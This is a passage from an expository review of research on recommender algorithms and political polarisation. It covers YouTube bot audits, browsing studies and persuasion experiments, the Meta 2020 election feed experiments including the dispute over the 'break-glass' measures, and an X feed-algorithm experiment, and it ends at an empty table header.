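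Haroon and colleagues also found an overall lean to the right, since even centrist bots got more right-wing videos than centrist or left-wing ones. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an audit of 360 bots from the same year, found a lean to the left. The two teams classified videos and built their bots' histories differently, and the direction of any overall lean remains unsettled.

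### What people watched and how they got there

Browsing records show what real viewers do, which matters because few people watch 100 partisan videos in a row and then accept whatever comes next. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, from the Computational Social Science Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, summarises a 2021 study of such records by Homa Hosseinmardi and others. If recommendations led people towards radical videos, those videos should become more common later in a viewing session. The researchers found that all six of their political and news categories became less common, which suggests that viewers move away from news altogether during long sessions.

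Browsing records of this kind omit recommendations that people saw but ignored. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recorded both browsing and recommendations, using a browser extension that 1,181 American adults installed between July and December 2020. They tracked "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised, and "extremist" channels, which include white supremacist ones. Academics, journalists and monitoring groups had compiled the lists of channels they used.

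Only 15 per cent of participants watched anything from an alternative channel, and 6 per cent watched anything from an extremist one. Just 0.6 per cent of participants accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on extremist channels. Most views came from people who already subscribed to a channel of the same type (93 per cent for alternative channels and 85 per cent for extremist ones). About half of the views came through links from outside YouTube, such as those on other social media sites.

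Chen and colleagues then counted rabbit holes, adding one condition at a time.

| Condition added | Participants | All video visits |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 7.3% | 0.17% |
| The video came from a more extreme type of channel than the one before | 5.4% | 0.07% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to that channel | 4.7% | 0.02% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 3.0% | 0.01% |

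The last two conditions help separate the algorithm's influence from the user's choices, because subscribing is a request for more of the same. But a recommendation may have led someone to subscribe, perhaps years before the study. Chen and colleagues call their count a lower bound for this and other reasons, and 3 per cent of a platform's users can be many people.

In 2019 YouTube changed its recommender to promote fewer videos that come close to breaking its rules, and the company says the time people spent watching such videos through recommendations then fell by half. Chen and colleagues studied the system after that change and note that susceptible viewers may already have been radicalised. The browsing records from the 2021 study cover 2016 to 2019, so they offer some evidence against a general slide into extremism under the older system, though only from what people watched.

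### Bots that begin as copies of a person

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined real histories with automated accounts. They took sequences of 120 videos that real people had watched on desktop computers and gave each sequence to four bots. All four watched the first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same record for each. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three ignored the person's choices and took the top "up next" video, a random video from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage. The researchers calculated

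gap = partisanship of the person's own videos − partisanship of the bot's recommended videos

A positive gap means that the person chose more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have supplied.

Of the 125 histories in the main experiment, 93 came from the roughly 1 per cent that were heavy in far-right news. The gap was small for centrists and grew with far-right viewing. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap with the "up next" bot by about 0.003, so ten widened it by about 0.03, more than a third of a standard deviation in videos' partisan scores. A test with far-left viewers gave similar results. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that recommendations play, if anything, a moderating role.

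This conclusion is compatible with Haroon and colleagues' findings because the two audits used different comparisons. A far-right viewer's recommendations can be well to the right of a centrist's but still well to the left of what the far-right viewer would choose. The sock puppets show the same pattern, since the slant of their first eight homepage recommendations rose by only 0.36 points when the slant of their training videos rose by 1 point.

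However, "moderating" here means only that a bot following recommendations watches less far-right content than the user does. Suppose three of Maya's ten recommendations are far-right videos, and she always clicks on one of those. A bot that chooses at random will watch 30 per cent far-right videos, and Maya will watch nothing else. The method attributes the whole difference to her preference, even though the recommender supplied every video she watched. The bots show what happens when someone lets the recommender decide, but measuring the effect of having recommendations at all would require a comparison with a YouTube without them. Recommendations Maya followed before the 120 videos began may also have partly shaped her preference.

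### How quickly recommendations "forget"

In a second experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had bots watch 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switch to a centrist's. After about 30 centrist videos, the sidebar recommendations looked like a centrist's, however long the far-right history had been. The homepage changed more slowly. Its recommendations also became roughly neutral on average after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared after 90, and a longer far-right history slowed the change.

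The sidebar may respond quickly partly because it depends heavily on the current video. *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026) found that the algorithm favours content similar to what the user is watching. The homepage has no current video to match, so it must rely more on the viewer's history.

The old recommendations fade only if the viewer starts watching something else, and a committed far-right viewer may never watch 30 centrist videos in a row. The bots also went through months' worth of viewing in two or three days in early 2023. Hosseinmardi and colleagues could not rule out a different result at normal speed.

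### Audits published in 2025 and 2026

Some of the newest papers contain older evidence. Brown and colleagues' paper appeared in 2026, but Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* had described an earlier version in 2022. Brown and colleagues asked real users to log into their own accounts and follow recommendations by a fixed rule, which removed the users' choices but kept their histories. They found mild echo chambers, which users' own behaviour mostly explained. The Brookings article reported that YouTube did not lead the vast majority of users down extremist rabbit holes. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) used bots with no viewing history to audit YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign.

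Audits from 2025 examined Shorts, YouTube's feed of brief videos. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) followed chains of recommendations and found that political content declined sharply as entertainment replaced it. In chains that began with videos about Taiwan, entertainment made up the majority after the first recommendation. *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025) compared still images and captions instead of whole videos. It also found that topics drifted, and that the recommender behaved differently for politically sensitive subjects.

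This drift resembles the decline of news over long sessions in the earlier browsing records. A politically interested viewer would see less politics of any kind, a narrowing of the feed that a left-right scale does not measure.

Most audits also ignore what a person does elsewhere online. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation Recommendations* (2026) describes a test in which bots read partisan or misleading news on other sites and then return to YouTube's homepage without logging in. If the homepage changes, a viewer's feed may reflect what they read on other sites, which researchers watching only YouTube would miss.

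### An imitation YouTube with two recommenders

Experiments with bots can't measure whether recommendations change opinions, so Liu and colleagues ran experiments on people. They built a site that looked like YouTube and recruited 8,883 participants for four studies.

| Study | Issue | Began | Recruited | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gun control | June 2021 | 2,583 | Balance of recommendations |
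| 2 | Minimum wage | April 2022 | 2,442 | Balance of recommendations |
| 3 | Minimum wage | April 2022 | 2,826 | Balance of recommendations |
| 4 | Minimum wage | May 2024 | 1,032 | Whether a fixed sequence grew more extreme |

In the first three studies, participants answered questions about the issue and visited the site about a week later. They started with a "seed" video the researchers had selected. The site then offered four real YouTube videos on the same issue, and the participant chose one. Participants watched up to five videos this way, and had to watch at least 30 seconds of each before skipping ahead. They then answered the questions again.

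Half of the recommendations in the *balanced* system took the same side as the video just watched and half took the other side. In the *slanted* system, three of the four took the same side. The researchers assigned the systems at random.

They also divided participants into thirds by their initial opinions. Liberals always began with a liberal video and conservatives with a conservative one. This avoided forcing people to watch views they would not have chosen, according to *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), a preprint covering the first three studies. The researchers randomly assigned moderates to begin with a liberal or a conservative video, so they could also measure the effect of the first video.

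According to the preprint, the researchers collected YouTube's own recommendations for each video and kept only those that were on topic and had a clear political side. These recommendations did not depend on anyone's viewing history. The experiment's site responded to each participant's latest choice by a fixed rule and used no other information about them, so the experiment tested slanted recommendations without the longer feedback loop.

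### Viewing changed more than opinion

The slanted system led conservatives to choose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than under the balanced system, and liberals to choose them 6 points more often.

Random clicking would produce a shift of about the same size. Someone who clicks at random in the slanted system has a 75 per cent chance of choosing a video on the seed's side at the first choice. A click on the other side reverses the next set of options, so the chance falls to 62.5, 56.3 and 53.1 per cent over the next three choices. The average is about 62 per cent, or 12 points above the balanced system's 50. The extra one-sided viewing could therefore occur without any change in taste. Liberals and conservatives did slightly prefer their own side, choosing it 4 to 5 points more often than chance under either system.

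Slanted recommendations had mixed effects on engagement. In Study 3, they added 7.3 minutes to the sessions of moderates who began with a liberal video, but in Study 1 they cut 4.9 minutes from the sessions of moderates who began with a conservative one. The researchers suggest that these "moderates" were still somewhat liberal and may have disliked getting three more conservative videos.

The researchers measured opinion by averaging each person's answers into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They found no consistent sign that the slanted system polarised people. It had a detectable effect in two of the twelve comparisons (four groups in each of three studies), both in Study 3. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who began with a conservative video moved 0.05. If every question had five possible answers, a shift of 0.03 would equal 12 per cent of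 people moving one step on each question. The researchers detected neither shift in Study 2, which covered the same issue with a different sample. Neither affective polarisation (the gap between warmth towards one's own party and warmth towards the other) nor trust in the media detectably changed.

Under the slanted system, moderates who began with a conservative seed video ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one, which helps show that the surveys could detect persuasion.

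Study 4 tested the rabbit-hole effect directly by removing choice. Each participant watched a fixed sequence of videos that took one side on the minimum wage and either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The sequences that became more extreme had no detectable additional effect compared with those that didn't. Whether moderates watched liberal or conservative videos made a modest difference, so the side the videos took mattered more than whether they became more extreme.

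### What 23 minutes cannot show

The average session lasted 23 minutes. Liu and colleagues point out that this is long for a persuasion experiment, since the median exposure in comparable studies from the same journal was 101 seconds. It is still very short compared with years of watching YouTube.

Suppose each session moved a person by 0.002 on the index. The first three studies could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so they would miss this. Fifty weekly sessions would add up to a shift of 0.1 if nothing faded. But if half of the total shift faded before each new session, it would level off at about 0.004. We cannot tell from the experiments which case is closer to the truth without knowing how long persuasion lasts. Andy Guess, a political scientist and one of the researchers, says in Pavlak (2025), in *Research Record*, that they can rule out modest effects in the short term but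 that the longer term is "a big challenge".

According to the preprint, participants in Studies 1 and 2 took another survey about a week after the session, which might have shown whether viewing had a delayed effect. The researchers did not analyse it because they had found no substantial effects immediately after viewing.

A susceptible minority can also go unnoticed in an average. If one person in a hundred moved by 0.5, halfway across the scale, the group average would move by only 0.005. Liu and colleagues found no differences by age, education, political interest or YouTube use, but the audience that Chen and colleagues identified was small and differed from other users in its resentment and channel subscriptions. For ethical reasons, the experiments avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism. A larger sample would give more statistical power, but the researchers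 had trouble recruiting even this many people for such a long task.

### Steering real accounts towards news

*Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) studied real accounts while YouTube kept learning from them. The researchers recruited 2,142 frequent users, who installed a browser extension for four weeks between November 2022 and January 2023. In the second and third weeks, the extension played news videos for one group in a hidden tab, one every ten minutes while the browser was open. YouTube recorded these videos as part of the person's viewing. The videos came from established news channels, with one left-leaning and one right-leaning video for every two from the centre. A second group saw banners about the benefits of following the news, and a third saw no change.

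The main analysis covers the 1,188 people who used YouTube enough during the study. In the hidden-video group, news rose from 7.9 per cent of recommendations in the first week to 16.4 per cent during the intervention, and was 19.0 per cent in the fourth week, after the hidden videos had stopped. The share of news in what people watched rose from 4.5 to 18.7 per cent, then fell to 8.7 per cent. The banners had no detectable effect.

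The persistence in recommendations does not necessarily conflict with the bots' rapid forgetting. The records contain about 113,000 watched videos, or at most 24 per participant per week on average, so many people would not have watched 30 videos in the final week. Homepages had also been slower to change, even for the bots.

Political variety also increased. The average slant of political and news recommendations for very conservative participants moved from +0.35 before the intervention to +0.24 after it. The videos they chose were further right than those recommended to them, at +0.59 before and +0.46 after. This agrees with the finding from the copied histories that strong partisans choose more partisan videos than YouTube offers them. The intervention did not reduce use of YouTube, and the hidden-video group was active on slightly more days than the control group.

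Yu and colleagues also estimated how the shares of news recommended and watched affected each other from one day to the next. A 1 per cent increase in the share recommended led to a 0.16 per cent increase in the share watched, while a 1 per cent increase in the share watched led to only a 0.02 per cent increase in the share recommended. Multiplying the two effects suggests that one trip round the loop returns about 0.3 per cent of the original change. On these estimates the loop fades quickly, unlike the runaway loops in some mathematical models, although each share also persisted somewhat on its own.

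The comparison probably understates how much viewing influences recommendations. YouTube draws on a long history, so one day's viewing should make little difference, whereas two weeks of hidden videos doubled the share of news. The daily figures are also less reliable than the comparison between randomly assigned groups, because they come from statistical models of ordinary variation.

At the end of the third week, participants answered questions about political participation, the accuracy of true and false claims, polarization and support for democratic norms. Yu and colleagues found no effect of news viewing on any of them. But this test compared people who watched more news with people who watched less, after adjusting for their assigned group and other differences. The amount of news they watched was not randomly assigned. The researchers also did not ask about the accuracy of current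 claims at the start, so they could not measure how each person's beliefs about those claims changed.

The treatment was also small, at about one extra news video per active day for two weeks. The videos were politically balanced, so the result provides little evidence about whether a one-sided feed would polarise people.

### Filtered news in Germany and the United States

*Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test* (2025) reports experiments that tested one-sided feeds on 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States. Working news recommenders selected articles according to each user's political orientation and interest. In both countries, a recommender biased towards users' political preferences made moderates more ideologically polarised, but it had no such effect on affective polarisation.

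The German and US results for moderates differ from most of those in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where only one group of moderates shifted detectably. This may be because the German and US recommenders matched articles to the person's own politics, while Liu and colleagues' imitation of YouTube matched videos to the last one watched, so a moderate could start on the side they liked less. The studies also used different media and issues, so they cannot show which difference mattered.

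Compared with a random selection of news, a politically balanced recommender in Germany reduced affective polarization among moderates but increased it among people with extreme views.

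## Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 US election

For the 2020 presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let academics work with its own researchers to change the feeds of users who agreed to take part. Researchers who study YouTube from outside have to imitate the site, use bots or ask people to install browser extensions. The first four papers from the Meta project appeared in July 2023, and more were still coming out in 2026.

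### A chronological feed for three months

Guess and colleagues (2023), in a *Science* paper on feed algorithms and political attitudes, studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a random group on each platform got a chronological feed while the rest kept the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed raised engagement. The chronological group spent substantially less time on the platforms and was less active there, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, explains that this group also liked, commented and reshared less, and spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

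Compared with the chronological feed, Facebook's algorithmic feed showed people a larger share of posts from both like-minded and opposing sources, and a smaller share from sources in the middle. Like-minded sources (friends, Pages and groups that share the user's political leaning) supplied 53.7 per cent of what people saw in the algorithmic feed and 48.1 per cent in the chronological one. Opposing sources supplied 20.7 per cent and 18.7 per cent. With either feed, people saw about 2.6 posts from their own side for every one from the other side.

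On both platforms, the chronological feed showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources than the algorithmic feed did. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, from about 3 per cent, but uncivil content fell by almost half.

The two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge or turnout. Cunningham (2023) puts the margin of error for affective polarisation at about 0.03 standard deviations either way.

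In a companion experiment, Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds for three months. The surveys again detected no change in polarisation, but they did detect a small fall in news knowledge, of 0.07 standard deviations. Knowledge fell because more of the reshared posts came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

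Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, measured how one-sided Facebook was for its American adult users. A Facebook classifier gave each user a score from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and each Page or group received the average score of its audience. Sources at 0.4 or below counted as liberal and sources at 0.6 or above as conservative.

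The median user got 50.4 per cent of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7 per cent from the opposing side. About a fifth of users (20.6 per cent) got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources, while 23.1 per cent got less than a quarter. Political content made up only 6.9 per cent of what the median user saw, and news 6.7 per cent.

The experiment covered 23,377 people over the same three months. For the treatment group, Facebook lowered the ranking of all posts from like-minded sources, including holiday photos, as far as it could without leaving some feeds nearly empty. The table compares the resulting mix with those in the other two experiments. The last column gives the Shannon entropy of the average mix, which has a maximum of 1.10 for three categories.

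| Facebook feed | Like-minded | Opposing side | Everything else | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual algorithm | 53.7% | 20.7% | 25.6% | 1.01 |
| No reshared posts | 51.1% | 19.7% | 29.2% | 1.02 |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | 33.2% | 1.03 |
| Like-minded sources ranked lower | 36.2% | 27.9% | 35.9% | 1.09 |

Ranking like-minded sources lower changed the mix of posts people saw far more than removing the algorithm did. The average person saw 92 like-minded posts a day instead of 143. If 14 per cent of the missing posts were political, roughly the share in the control group of Guess and colleagues, people saw about seven fewer political posts a day from their own side.

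Time spent on Facebook did not change significantly. People liked, clicked and commented on fewer like-minded posts in total because they saw fewer, but they were more likely to respond to each one they saw. They were also less likely to respond to each post from the opposing political side. A recommender that learned from those responses could restore the old mix, but the researchers' intervention prevented that here.

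Nyhan and colleagues measured eight main outcomes, among them affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims that favoured a person's own party. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 s.d. of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 s.d. or more on all of them. The eighth estimate, for how consistently people's votes and views of candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056 s.d. towards more consistency and was not significant after correction for the number of tests. None of 272 comparisons between subgroups was significant either.

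These results are precise by the standards of persuasion research, but national opinion moves slowly. Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by an average of about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. Three months of Facebook could add as much as a year of that growth, and the chronological feed experiment would probably not detect it.

Cunningham makes a version of this argument, estimating very roughly that the total effect of social media, over many years and on everyone at once, could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. An undetected effect of 0.03 standard deviations would then become 0.3 to 0.6, out of a national rise in polarisation of about 1.1. But he doubts that social media is the main cause, because polarisation was rising for two decades before social media existed, grew fastest between 1996 and 2012 among groups that used the internet least,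 and has not risen consistently in other countries.

### Removing an influence late

Everyone in these experiments already used Facebook or Instagram, and many had spent years choosing friends, Pages and groups, some of which the platform had suggested. The chronological feed reordered posts from that network but did not replace the network or undo what people had learned from it.

Suppose Maya joins Facebook in 2012 and rates her warmth towards the opposing party at 50 out of 100. Over two years her feed lowers the rating to 40, where it stays. If researchers remove the algorithm in 2020, she and similar people in the control group all remain at 40, so the experiment finds no effect. An experiment that had assigned feeds at random in 2012 would have found an effect of 10 points.

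The answer changes if her opinion needs constant reinforcement. If she regained half of the remaining lost warmth each month without the algorithm, she would be back at about 49 after three months, and the experiment would easily detect the difference. The null results are therefore evidence against a large effect that fades within weeks once the feed changes, but they provide little evidence about first impressions that last. Similarly, switching off the recommender after the learning phase of the alien-learning experiment would not have shown participants the categories they had missed.

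Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot measure the effects of earlier use or of use over many years, and they call for experiments with new users. They found no sign that the effect varied with how long people had been on Facebook. This is slightly reassuring, but even people who joined in 2019 would already have formed many opinions by the autumn of 2020. For ethical reasons, the experiment reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and an increase might do more harm than a reduction does good. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) describes evidence from X which suggests that the effect of switching an algorithm on can differ from the effect of switching it off.

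Participants with a chronological feed still read posts from people with algorithmic feeds, which also complicates the results. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* notes that experiments of this kind miss any effect of ranking on what people choose to post.

### The emergency measures

Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary changes, which it called "break-glass" measures, to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud and other inflammatory material. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, which altered the algorithmic feed during the experiment.

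Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Meta data to track views of links to more than a thousand news outlets. The share of views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 per cent between election day, 3 November 2020, and early March 2021. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argued that the emergency measures might account for a considerable part of that gap, so readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation.

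For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained about 59. If the measures cut the algorithmic figure by 24 per cent throughout the study, a rough calculation puts it at about 78 without them (59 ÷ 0.76). The gap between the feeds would then be 22 per cent instead of 41 per cent. The true correction is probably smaller, because views of untrustworthy content only began to fall almost six weeks into the experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, so even the range of 22 to 41 per cent is uncertain.

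Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's “Break Glass” Measures*, reports that the original researchers stood by their methods and results, and said they had always described the findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had also warned in their paper that a different ranking system might give different results. *Science*, which published the paper, ran an editorial alongside the criticism. Its editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, said the paper needed no correction but readers should know about the concerns, according to Wall Street Journal passages reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions.

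The measures also matter, though less, for the results on attitudes. A calmer algorithmic feed might polarise people less than the usual one, which would make the algorithm look less harmful than it normally is. However, the project's first survey after the vote opened on 4 November, so many of the answers must mostly reflect the weeks before the drop that the critics measured. A second survey ran from 9 to 23 December, after Meta had withdrawn some of the measures. Jackson, who helped write a leaked congressional memo describing twelve of them, notes that Facebook stopped demoting posts with voter-fraud keywords on 30 November and relaxed its demotion of likely hate speech in early December. The dates of most of the other measures are not public.

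The academics who worked with Meta took no money from the company, registered their analysis plans before they had the data, and had the final say over what they published. Meta could reject a proposed study only on legal, privacy or practical grounds. The main difficulty with its role was that it supplied the data, ran the platform, and alone knew everything that was changing. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as its independent observer, called the studies rigorous but said, in a remark quoted by Iyer, that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

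### Offering people the other side's news

Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, ran an earlier experiment without Facebook's help, recruiting Americans through Facebook advertisements in February and March 2018. At the end of a survey completed by 37,494 people, one random group saw buttons for following up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC and the *New York Times*. Another saw buttons for up to four conservative outlets, such as Fox News and the *National Review*, and a control group saw none. Nobody was paid to follow an outlet, but about half of those shown the buttons followed at least one.

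The experiment changed the supply of posts but not how Facebook ranked them. Facebook still selected which of the outlets' posts to show, and people still chose what to read, so the feedback loop continued. People visited the websites of the outlets they had been offered, even when those outlets leaned the opposite way politically. Over two weeks, the difference in slant between the sites the two groups visited was 14 per cent of the usual gap between liberals and conservatives.

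About two months later, people who had been offered the other side's outlets scored 0.03 standard deviations lower on affective polarisation than people who had been offered their own side's. That is the intention-to-treat effect, and the effect on those who actually followed an outlet was about 0.06. On a 100-point scale of warmth towards the parties, the gap between the parties narrowed by 0.58 points by the first estimate and 0.96 by the second. Reading the other side's news apparently made people dislike its supporters and politicians a little less, but their opinions on political issues and figures did not detectably change.

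Levy also found that people saw substantially fewer posts from a newly followed outlet if its politics opposed their own. That looks like a filter bubble in the strict sense, since people had chosen to follow the outlet in both cases. It is also hard to reconcile with the near-constant ratio between the two sides in the 2020 feeds. The results may differ because the 2020 figures count everything from friends, Pages and groups, while Levy looked only at news outlets that people had just followed at a researcher's suggestion.

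Levy's effect on polarisation conflicts less with the 2020 results than it seems to. At 0.03 standard deviations, it is about the smallest effect that the chronological-feed experiment could reliably detect. The studies also made different comparisons. Levy compared news from one side with news from the other, whereas much of what replaced the like-minded posts in the 2020 experiment came from sources in the middle and was not about politics.

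### Leaving the platforms

Paying people to quit a platform removes the algorithm, but it also removes messages from friends, groups, advertisements and arguments in the comments, and frees up much of an hour each day. Before the 2018 midterm elections, Hunt Allcott and others paid people to leave Facebook for about a month, in a study of 2,897 people. An overall index of political polarisation fell by 0.16 standard deviations (s.d.) among those who left. Cunningham objects that this result relied heavily on a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Without that question, the effect halves and is no longer significant. Affective polarisation fell by a statistically insignificant 0.06 s.d., while polarisation on issues fell by a significant 0.10 s.d.

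The 2020 project repeated the experiment on a larger scale. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. It offered 27 per cent of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. The estimates are effects on people who actually stayed off, not intention-to-treat effects.

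Polarisation on issues did not change, and the results rule out an effect larger than 0.04 s.d. Affective polarisation fell by 0.031 s.d. for Facebook and 0.030 s.d. for Instagram, but neither estimate met the study's threshold for significance. The Facebook estimate is almost identical to Levy's and is equivalent to about a year and a half of the national trend. The data are about as consistent with a small effect as with no effect.

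Leaving Facebook had mixed effects on knowledge. People who left were worse at recognising recent news events, by 0.098 s.d., but may have become better at telling true stories from false ones (by 0.042 s.d., not significant after correction). For instance, fewer of them believed that millions of ballots were fraudulent. If a feed both informs and misinforms people, the two effects can offset each other and leave an overall knowledge score almost unchanged.

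People who left Facebook spent around 11 more minutes a day on Instagram, other social apps and news apps, many of which have their own recommenders. That extra time was equal to about a quarter of the time the control group spent on the Facebook app. After the payments ended, those who had left still spent 23 per cent less time on Facebook than the control group through late December.

### Removing advertisements and repeat offenders

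*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), a later paper from the project, reports an experiment that removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks before the election. The samples included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effects on the outcomes measured, which the working-paper version lists as including knowledge, polarisation and turnout. Most presidential advertisements went to a party's own supporters, and the most common kind asked for money, so the experiment may have removed few attempts at persuasion.

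In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70 per cent. They found no measurable effects on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had previously seen a lot of content from these sources. But the treatment was small for most participants. The computer scientist Marian-Andrei Rizoiu calculates in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that it removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. The control group's feeds were also subject to the emergency measures.

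Exposure to untrustworthy sources was very uneven. The median Facebook user got 1.1 per cent of their content from them, but 23 per cent of users received nearly 80 per cent of all such content. For the most exposed 2.5 per cent, untrustworthy sources supplied about 60 per cent of the political and social posts they saw from Pages and groups. Removal should matter most for these users, but the estimates for heavy consumers are less precise than those for everyone else. A source counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it at least twice, so misleading material they missed stayed in both groups' feeds. Meta ended that fact-checking programme in the United States in April 2025, so researchers can no longer repeat the experiment there in the same form.

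## X in 2023: switching the feed algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments removed the feed algorithm for people who had used it for years. A field experiment on X, formerly Twitter, switched the algorithm off for some users and on for others who had not been using it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that switching the algorithm on moved some political opinions to the right, but switching it off did not move them back.

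### Two experiments in one

X has a chronological feed, "Following", and an algorithmic feed, "For you", which is the default. The algorithmic feed hides some posts from followed accounts, moves others up and adds posts from accounts the user does not follow.

In July 2023 the polling company YouGov surveyed Americans who used X at least several times a month. It assigned each of them at random to one of the two feeds and paid them $2.50 to stay on it until a second survey about seven weeks later. In all, 4,965 people completed both surveys. Before the study, 76 per cent of them used the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one, so random assignment created two separate comparisons:

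- **Switching on:** of the people who began on the chronological feed, 580 moved to the algorithmic feed and 626 stayed where they were.
- **Switching off:** of the people who began on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 moved to the chronological feed and 1,918 stayed.

The researchers worked without X's cooperation, which avoided the kind of dispute that arose over Meta's role but meant they had to rely mostly on participants' own reports of which feed they used. About 85 per cent said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time. The results are intention-to-treat effects, and estimates for the people who complied are very similar.

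Participants used their own accounts on the live platform, so the recommender could keep learning from them. The experiment does not isolate the effect of that learning, because the two feeds also show posts from different accounts. A fixed selection of popular posts from strangers might have had effects similar to those of the algorithmic feed.

### Opinions moved but party loyalties did not

The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95 per cent intervals for switching on. None of the switching-off effects is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

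| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02 |
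| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The combined index is the most reliable measure of opinion, because a study that tests many outcomes separately will find some effects by chance. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that effects of this size are small by conventional standards but appeared after only seven weeks.

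People who switched to the algorithmic feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (95 per cent interval 0.8 to 10.2) and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively (1.8 to 13.0). They also scored 4.7 points higher (0.7 to 8.7) on a 100-point measure of how much they prioritised issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime.

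The engagement figure comes from survey answers about use of X, and part of the rise came from fewer people cutting back. Among people who switched to the algorithm, 82.1 per cent used X at least as much as before, compared with 76.8 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

The null result for partisanship and affective polarisation is precise, since a rough calculation from the published figures rules out effects larger than about 0.04 s.d. in either direction. In Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, communication researcher Judith Möller considers this pattern typical of media effects. News coverage often changes which issues people find important, but less readily changes their values or party identification. Other ways of ranking posts may still affect polarisation more than switching between X's two feeds did. In a ten-day experiment on X during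 the 2024 campaign, reported in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, changing how much partisan hostility people saw did change their polarisation.

### Why switching off is not the reverse

Switching the algorithm on and switching it off do seem to have had effects of different sizes on the combined index, though the fact that only one was statistically significant would not be enough to show this. If switching off simply reversed switching on, the index should have fallen by 0.12 s.d., but it rose by 0.02. By a rough calculation, the 95 per cent interval for this gap of 0.14 is about 0.05 to 0.24. The switching-off test was also three times as large, so a small sample does not explain its null result. For engagement, the two effects could easily be the same size.

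The averages for all four groups show the pattern more directly.

| Feed before the study | Feed during the study | Republican priorities (out of 100) | Investigations unacceptable | Negative about Zelensky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
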